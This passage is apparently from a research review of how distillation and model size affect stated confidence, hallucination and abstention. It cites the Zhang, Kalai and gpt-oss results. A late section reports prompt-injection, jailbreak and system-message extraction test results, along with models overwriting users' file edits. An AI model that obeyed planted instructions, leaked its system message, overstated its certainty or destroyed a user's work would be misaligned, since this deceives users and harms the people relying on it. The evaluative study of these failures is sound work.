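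The propositions show that the teacher's certainty is a bad target, but they don't show how closely a student will follow it. The proposition about variety concerns reasoning, and a model that always writes the same solution could still state 60% confidence. The teacher's certainty may also have a simpler cause. The worked answer in the published SDFT prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher could be copying that figure rather than judging the answer.

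### Confidence before and after distillation

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model has to choose the right program function and fill in its inputs.

| Model and test | Distillation | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | none | 89.7 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 0.307 |
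| | SDFT | 97.2 | 49.1 | 48.1 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 93.5 | 80.6 | 12.9 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | none | 97.1 | 64.7 | 32.4 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 99.6 | 67.6 | 32.0 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 97.3 | 66.2 | 31.1 | 0.504 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | none | 83.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 88.2 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 0.397 |
| | SDPO | 94.9 | 63.0 | 31.9 | 0.505 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | none | 91.1 | 54.4 | 36.7 | 0.351 |
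| | SDFT | 98.1 | 67.6 | 30.5 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 98.5 | 68.0 | 30.5 | 0.494 |

In all eight of the paper's comparisons, mean confidence rose but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed. On chemistry, for example, SDFT raised Qwen's confidence by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1, which cut the gap from 59 points to 48. ECE and the Brier score also improved in all eight. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap.

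The claim is better supported if overconfidence is measured as the ratio of the actual error rate to the rate implied by stated confidence. Before distillation, Qwen's stated confidence on chemistry implied a 10.3% error rate, and its actual error rate was 69.0%, nearly 7 times as high. After SDFT, the implied rate was 2.8% and the actual rate 50.9%, about 18 times as high. This ratio rose clearly in six of the eight comparisons. Someone who checks only answers with low stated confidence would therefore catch fewer of the distilled model's errors.

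The worst result was on tool use, where Qwen's ranking score fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The strict treatment of ties could explain some of the fall, but even if every remaining pair were a tie, AUROC would be only 0.54. The reported SDFT accuracies are all multiples of 1/68, so the test probably has 68 questions, of which the distilled model got 46 right and 22 wrong. If two of the wrong answers had a lower stated confidence and nearly all the other answers tied at 100%, the ranking score would be about 0.09. However, the ranking score rose in six of the eight comparisons, including all four with SDPO.

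Models can also become overconfident without an informed teacher. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same models by ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no teacher, ECE was higher than after SDPO in three of the four settings and slightly lower in the fourth (0.286 against 0.314). *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on correct answers improved Qwen3-4B's calibration on AIME 2025 but raised its ECE from 0.218 to 0.272 on GPQA Diamond, which was outside the training domain.

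### Using the student's own success rate

The remedy in *The Illusion of Certainty* keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning and replaces its confidence. For each training question, the student makes $K$ attempts without extra information, and a program marks them. The new target is the share that are right:

$$\hat\mu(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k$$

If the student succeeds in six of eight attempts at a question, its target confidence is 0.75. The training program replaces the confidence line in the student's answer and any confidence figure in the teacher's prompt with that figure, then applies the usual loss. The student learns to predict its success rate from the question, so it needs only one attempt in use.

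Eight attempts worked about as well as 16 or 32. With one attempt, the target can only be 0 or 1, so the model again learns extreme confidence. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so the remedy only requires grading them, while SDFT must also generate the extra attempts.

The table gives results without and with the remedy. The "Constant" column shows the Brier score of a model that has the same accuracy as the remedied one and always states that accuracy as its confidence.

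| Model and test | Method | ECE | Brier score | Constant | Gap with remedy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDFT | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.477 → 0.281 | 0.250 | −11.8 |
| | SDPO | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.177 → 0.134 | 0.158 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.320 → 0.242 | 0.208 | −0.7 |
| | SDPO | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.303 → 0.164 | 0.206 | −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDFT | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.423 → 0.260 | 0.247 | 8.1 |
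| | SDPO | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.281 → 0.210 | 0.230 | 22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.303 → 0.186 | 0.201 | 17.0 |
| | SDPO | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.308 → 0.197 | 0.219 | 11.0 |

Calibration improved in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. Every ranking score also rose, and Qwen's score on tool use recovered from 0.085 to 0.555 with SDFT. The remedy did not change the number of parameters, so small size did not cause the part of the overconfidence that disappeared.

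The improvement was less complete than the gaps suggest. Zhang and colleagues call Qwen's gap of −0.7 points on tool use exceptionally well aligned, but its ECE is still 0.228, so overconfidence on some answers must be offsetting underconfidence on others. Some of that ECE may be due to chance, because 68 questions leave only a few answers in each bin. The Brier score doesn't depend on bins, and in three of the four SDFT settings it is still worse than if the model had stated the same confidence for every answer. All four SDPO models with the remedy score better than that constant.

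The remedy also needs a way to grade answers, which many open-ended tasks lack. As a substitute, the researchers counted how often the student's attempts agreed with an answer from the informed teacher. With this method, ECE for Qwen with SDFT was 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on tool use, only slightly worse than with a grading program. The substitute works only to the extent that the teacher's answers are correct.

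Another approach is to penalize miscalibration during reinforcement learning. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, one such method reached an ECE of 0.143 with Qwen on chemistry questions, nearly the same as the remedy, but its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy does not have to fall, however. The training method in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* achieved higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three of its tests and did not worsen calibration on GPQA Diamond.

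The training target can also come from inside the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains a linear probe to estimate, from a reasoning model's activations, whether its answer is right. The probe is well calibrated on factual questions even where the stated confidence is too high, for example 90% for a wrong answer. The method replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score and fine-tunes a model on the result. The paper also cites evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the model will be right.

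### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with SDFT on one task and tested them on the other. The table gives ECE, followed by the confidence and accuracy of the model with the remedy, in percent.

| Trained on → tested on | Model | No distillation | SDFT | SDFT with remedy | Confidence / accuracy with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tool use → chemistry | Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.358 | 33.4 / 44.3 |
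| | Olmo-3-7B | 0.492 | 0.574 | 0.371 | 75.2 / 38.1 |
| chemistry → tool use | Qwen3-8B | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.307 | 95.4 / 64.7 |
| | Olmo-3-7B | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.320 | 86.4 / 54.4 |

Qwen's calibration error on chemistry was already 0.587 before distillation and rose only to 0.599, which the paper describes as a complete collapse of calibration. Training on tool use had failed to reduce the error. SDFT made calibration slightly worse in all four cases, most noticeably for Olmo on chemistry.

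They also argue that the remedy teaches a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into honest confidence, but the evidence is mixed. After training on chemistry, Qwen still stated 95% confidence on tool use while getting 65% right. After training on tool use, it became much less confident on chemistry, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. But its ranking score there was 0.348 with the remedy and 0.353 without, so it had become no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

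In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on one task and then the other. Qwen's ECE on chemistry, the later task, was 0.513 with ordinary SDFT and 0.126 with the remedy. They say the remedy prevents "calibration forgetting", but they tested each model on the task it had learned last, and forgetting would show up on the earlier task.

The Salesforce researchers did not report SDPO's calibration on unfamiliar tasks, where its gains in accuracy may not last. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on five subjects, one at a time, and tested each copy on the other four. Average accuracy on the other subjects fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points after training on each of the four science subjects, and rose by 0.9 points after training on tool use. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it changed by about two points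 at most. This study did not measure stated confidence. However, the narrowing overconfidence gaps in the Salesforce tests depended on accuracy rising. If a student's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell by 12 points, its gap would widen by 12 points.

A similar loss occurs in mathematics. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without the solution in the prompt. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on the answers written with the solution, but only to 51.0% after training on the others. Training with SDPO and full solutions lowered the score by about 40%. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the missing expressions of doubt, which can prompt a model to check a step or try another approach. The answers written with the solution were also about a sixth as long,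 so this comparison can't separate the effect of losing doubt from that of learning to stop early.

The solution's influence may vary with the method. Adhinarta and colleagues studied another form of self-distillation on mathematics and found that removing the solution from the teacher's prompt barely changed the probabilities the teacher assigned to the student's text. In that method, the teacher reasoned at length and the student did not, and most of the gain came from transferring the longer style of reasoning. They did not test the tokens that state confidence, where having the solution could matter more.

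### Does size matter?

These experiments use small models, but they give little reason to think that small size causes the problem. The teacher and student have the same number of parameters, so they differ only because of the extra information in the teacher's prompt. A student distilled from a much larger model may have a different problem, because that teacher may be right more often without any extra information.

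Zhang and colleagues also applied SDFT to six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Mean stated confidence stayed near 100% at every size. At that level, the overconfidence gap almost equals the error rate, so a less accurate small model is worse calibrated than a large one with the same confidence. The small model therefore fails the standard of robustness parity, but it does so because it is less capable overall and its confidence isn't lower to match.

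With the remedy, stated confidence rose with model size and accuracy. The smallest model was right about 58% of the time but stated a confidence of roughly 30%. The paper describes this as a faithful reflection of the model's limitations, but it is about 28 points too low. The paper also suggests, without testing it, that such a model could answer questions locally when it is confident and send the rest to a larger model. This could still be useful, though the small model would send on many questions it could have answered.

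They call the persistence of overconfidence a "scaling law of miscalibration", but there is no formula relating size to calibration, and their own test of 12 leading models on chemistry contains exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean confidence equal to its accuracy, 83.8%, with an ECE of 0.027. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, at 60.8% confidence and 63.3% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was 99.7% with 71.9% accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was 100% with 56.7%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the spread shows that large models can be calibrated well or badly, depending on their training.

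### From a large teacher to a small student

Studies of distillation from a larger model give more direct evidence about whether calibration transfers, but most measure the probabilities a model assigns to tokens or answer choices, not the confidence it states in words. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students of 198 million parameters on teachers of several sizes. The teachers were well calibrated, with ECE between 0.4% and 0.6%. Students trained on a teacher's full probabilities were also well calibrated, and longer training improved their calibration. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token were overconfident, and longer training made their calibration worse.

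Suppose the teacher accurately gives one next word a 70% probability and another 30%. A student trained on both probabilities learns to give the first word 70%, while a student trained only on the top choice learns to give it nearly 100%, even though it will be right only 70% of the time. Both kinds of student have 198 million parameters, so size can't explain the difference in confidence.

Fine-tuning on text that the teacher samples freely should be closer to the full-probability case, because each continuation appears about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply. But developers often keep only traces with correct answers, as DeepSeek did for R1's reasoning data. This filter removes the teacher's failures, and therefore the evidence of how often such reasoning goes wrong. It could make students overconfident, much as training on the top choice does, although *Distillation Scaling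 Laws* did not test this kind of filtering.

Copying a teacher's probabilities accurately does not make a student well calibrated if the teacher is miscalibrated. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a large teacher averaged 74.5% confidence on multiple-choice questions but 44.7% accuracy, a gap of 30 points. Its student averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy, a gap of 21 points. The researchers then trained a probe on the teacher's internal activations and used the probe's better-calibrated probabilities as targets. This reduced the student's gap to 6 points, with 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. However, averages like these can hide errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

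A well-calibrated teacher doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that the standard distillation loss can transfer accuracy without transferring calibration, and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that distillation adds distortions of its own. The teacher's calibration may still affect what the student learns. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 17 teachers and found a strong correlation between a teacher's calibration error and its student's accuracy. This result concerns accuracy in deep learning generally, and the correlation doesn't show that recalibrating a teacher would improve its student.

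Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, have the least evidence. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) concluded that the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents "remains largely untested". They found no paper that checks whether a student's confidence in finishing a task matches its success rate on its own attempts.

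Lin and colleagues give two reasons to expect a student's stated confidence to be inaccurate. The student makes different mistakes from its teacher, so it reaches situations the teacher rarely met, and it is less able to recover from them. Suppose that after a mistake, a teacher still completes 80% of tasks and its student completes 40%. If the student has learned to state the teacher's 80% confidence at that point, it will be overconfident by 40 percentage points. On-policy distillation might help because it trains the student on situations the student itself reaches, but Lin and colleagues found no test of whether it does.

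## Factual errors and abstention in small and large models from one developer

A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. A small model may give more wrong answers than a large one because it has learned fewer facts, or because it declines less often when it lacks the answer. Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weights models that OpenAI released in August 2025, helps to separate these causes. OpenAI describes one training process for both, so size is the main known difference. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one 21 billion, a ratio of 5.6. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and the larger uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller 3.6 billion, a ratio of only 1.4.

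The abstract of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both models as "trained using large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning", but the card's sections on training cover only the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions only "techniques informed by" o3 and other internal models. OpenAI has not named the teacher or published the data. Since both gpt-oss models are distilled, at least four of the five open-weights models that Golikov and colleagues tested on scrambled AIME problems are distilled. OpenAI released no undistilled version of either gpt-oss model, so comparing the two can show the effect of size on distilled models but cannot isolate the effect of distillation.

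### Level on mathematics, far apart on facts

The table gives accuracy in percent. The AIME and GPQA scores are for the highest reasoning setting without tools. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA consists of factual questions about people. Neither model could search the web on these two tests.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
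| AIME 2025 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1 | 71.5 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| PersonQA | 29.8 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 2.3 |
| SimpleQA | 16.8 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 2.8 |

The two models' AIME scores differ by less than one question out of 30, but their scores on the harder HMMT contest differ by 15 points. On GPQA, which requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, the smaller model scores somewhat lower.

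The larger model answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as the smaller one, and its odds of a correct answer were 2.8 times as high. The gap in percentage points is similar to the one on GPQA, but percentage points understate differences between scores near zero, as they do near 100%. SimpleQA also has enough questions to rule out chance as the cause of the gap, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points.

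### Why facts need more parameters than procedures

A procedure can be much shorter than the list of answers it produces. For example, a short rule for adding and carrying covers all 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. But no rule gives the year a particular museum opened, so a model has to store each such year separately.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) calculates that storing a founding year takes $\log_2 500\approx 9$ bits if it could be any of about 500 years. Better training methods can't reduce that. Earlier experiments suggest that a language model can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-20b could hold at most 42 billion bits and gpt-oss-120b 234 billion, and both need some of that capacity for language and reasoning.

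Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested open-weights models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation among 93 models. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters 41%. This fits the two gpt-oss models, which have similar active parameter counts and mathematics scores but differ widely in total parameters and factual knowledge.

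Li also checked whether newer models answer more obscure factual questions correctly than older models of the same size. On reasoning and general benchmarks, small models have improved so fast that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, accuracy on those questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is not clearly different from zero.

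The close fit between size and knowledge comes partly from how Li chose the questions. He dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly, so the remaining questions favor stronger models.

Small models fail SimpleQA even though they have room for its answers. Forty-two billion bits would hold over 4 billion founding years, so gpt-oss-20b could easily memorize 4,000 answers if its developer trained it on them. But nobody knows in advance which rare facts users will ask for, and a model that learns fewer of them will miss more of any sample. Small models may also learn less from each mention of a fact. Li cites an experiment in which 7-billion-parameter models learned facts from text more effectively than 1-billion-parameter ones.

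More parameters can't supply facts that the training data barely contains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the error rate of a well-calibrated pretrained model. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, whatever its size. Further training can prevent these errors by teaching the model to say it doesn't know.

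### Not knowing and not admitting it

OpenAI's model card attributes the smaller gpt-oss model's results to less world knowledge and adds that smaller models "tend to hallucinate more", or state more falsehoods. The next table separates wrong answers from abstentions to check the second claim. The last column, the hallucination rate, shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. All figures are percentages.

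| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8 | 78.2 | 5.0 | 94 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7 | 91.4 | 1.9 | 98 |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | 49.1 | 21.1 | 70 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 53.2 | 31.3 | 63 |

The smaller model gave more wrong answers on both tests, but it did not consistently guess more. On SimpleQA, both models guessed almost every time. On PersonQA, the smaller model more often declined to answer, and it guessed on a smaller share of the questions it could not get right. Its extra errors therefore come mostly from knowing less. Both models guess readily, which suggests that this tendency comes from their training rather than their size.

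The card also reports an opposite result on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions give too little information to answer, and the correct response is to say so. The larger model did this 87% of the time and the smaller one 79%. When the text did contain the answer, the scores were nearly the same, at 90% for the larger model and 89% for the smaller one.

Two other OpenAI models show how much training can change how often a model guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, would rank slightly higher by accuracy. It answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%.

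The newer model's abstentions were also well chosen. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. If o4-mini had declined 51 more questions at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only a rough measure of how well gpt-5-thinking-mini identifies questions it would get wrong. OpenAI has not published either model's size or said whether it distilled them, and the same is true of GPT-5.4 mini.

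OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a small model to detect its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in the language, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether that is enough to answer. Training in reasoning may also help. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason at length, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But o4-mini also reasons at length and rarely declines, so reasoning alone is not enough.

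### A scoring rule that makes abstention pay

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They suspect that training models to do well on such tests also teaches them to guess.

They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

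$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

The table applies the rule to the SimpleQA results, in points per 100 questions.

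| Model | $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | 22 − 3 × 26 = −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | 24 − 3 × 75 = −201 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8 | −61.4 | −217.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7 | −84.7 | −267.5 |

At a threshold of 75%, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 145 points higher than o4-mini, although it doesn't answer more questions correctly. o4-mini scores higher only at thresholds below about 4%, where errors carry almost no penalty. At the 75% threshold, both models would do better by declining every question, which scores zero. Only 46% of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were right, and it would need 75% to break even. These scores may be too harsh, because the models were not told about the penalty and might have declined more often if they had been.

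### A small Claude model that guesses less

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects, including law, medicine and software, in *AA-Omniscience*, an independent benchmark from Artificial Analysis. They told each model in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. Their index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the rule above with $t=0.5$.

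Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 31% wrongly. Anthropic's smaller and cheaper Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly. But it gave a wrong answer to just 26% of the questions it did not get right, compared with about 49% for Opus. Haiku therefore answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, which gives it an index of about −6.

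Which Claude model is better therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At $t=0.5$, Opus leads by about 11 points. The two are equal at a threshold of about 0.68, and at $t=0.75$ Haiku scores about −50 and Opus −58. Haiku gives less than half as many correct answers but is more likely to abstain when it can't answer correctly. It was also the newer model, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of generation. Anthropic has not published the size of either model or a full account of how it trained them.

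Haiku is cautious about obscure facts, but it can still accept a false premise in a user's question. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that summarizes one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports developers publish with new models), reports that Haiku 4.5 rejected false premises 56.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for the still more capable Mythos Preview.

In the study by Jackson and colleagues, larger open-weights models were generally more accurate but did not consistently guess less. Two Nvidia models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had a higher index than others of similar or larger size. Nvidia built both by cutting down a larger model and then using distillation to repair the damage, so distillation doesn't always make a model guess. Inkling-Small also guessed slightly less than its teacher by this measure. However, the index favors cautious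 models, and one that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36.

### Search tools and hidden instructions

A small model can compensate for missing facts by searching the web, and browsing tends to reduce factual errors, according to OpenAI's card. But attackers can plant instructions in the web pages the model reads, which is called prompt injection. To use search safely, a small model has to keep following its developer's instructions when other text contradicts them.

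OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then messages from the company that built the application, then user messages. The card reports tests of whether a user can override the higher levels, as well as tests with known jailbreaks and with harmful requests in long, difficult conversations. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model failed. The jailbreak figures are averages over four kinds of request, and the conversation figures are averages over eleven.

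| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Difficult conversations | 11.8 | 15.2 | 17.4 |
| User extracts the system message | 16.8 | 11.9 | 0.7 |
| User overrides the system message | 22.0 | 36.1 | 8.3 |
| Forbidden phrase, set by system message | 8.8 | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| Forbidden phrase, set by application developer | 9.1 | 33.9 | 8.8 |
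| Secret password, set by system message | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Secret password, set by application developer | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The smaller model fails about twice as often on known jailbreaks, but both failure rates are low, so the gap is small. A new attack might show a larger gap. OpenAI had reported a similarly close result in April 2025, when o3 resisted 97% of the attacks in a jailbreak test and o4-mini resisted 96%.

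The gap is much wider when a user tries to make the model write a forbidden phrase. When the application's developer set the rule, gpt-oss-20b broke it 34% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 9%. The smaller model failed to protect a secret password about 5% of the time. This may be because a user can type the forbidden phrase and ask the model to repeat it, but can't do this with a password they don't know. The smaller model was better than the larger one at keeping its system message secret, so it isn't weaker at everything involving conflicting instructions.

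The prompt contains the rule, so missing knowledge can't explain these failures. The smaller model may have learned less from the same training. A small model may still do well, since o4-mini failed less than 10% of the time on all six tests of conflicting instructions, but OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know why both gpt-oss models do worse than o4-mini here, and that developers can fine-tune the gpt-oss models to resist attacks they encounter.

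### Three sizes of GPT-5.6

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing some of these results for whole families of models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers the flagship model Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna. Its *Deployment safety* page lists later GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna. The table includes the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, for comparison, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
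|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists prompt injection through connected services (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Resists prompt injection through search and program functions (%) | 91.0 | 94.6 | 89.7 | – |
| Avoids overwriting a user's changes (%) | 83 | 81 | 73 | 88 |
| Avoids overwriting and completes the task (%) | 44 | 37 | 32 | 44 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 51.8 |

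Model size has no consistent effect on resistance to prompt injection. The first test is too easy to separate the models, and the middle-sized Terra did best on the second. In August, OpenAI added a harder test in which another model generated the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna, the smallest model, had the lowest rate, but the differences are under one percentage point. A weaker model may also try to follow a planted instruction and fail, as some of the weakest small models do with jailbreaks.

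The models' ranking is clearer when they have to do difficult work without damaging anything. In the overwriting test, researchers insert a user's changes into the files a model is editing. Luna destroyed them in 27% of cases and Sol in 17%. OpenAI also tested factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors and found that larger models tended to do better, but the card gives no figures for Terra and Luna.

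OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra's performance as competitive with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. Terra scores about six points higher than GPT-5.5 on the clinicians' questions, the same on the easier prompt-injection test, and seven points lower on the overwriting test by either measure. Part of the gap on the overwriting test may come from the setup, because OpenAI had tested earlier models with extra instructions to be careful and trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without them.

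OpenAI discloses less about these small models than about gpt-oss-20b. The GPT-5.6 card has one short account of training for all three models. It describes reinforcement learning but doesn't give the models' sizes or indicate whether OpenAI distilled Terra and Luna from Sol. *GPT-5.6 Luna*, an assessment by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Ireland, found a public summary of the training data for Luna but none for Sol or Terra. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Luna's training data left out the kind of careful editing on which the model does worst.
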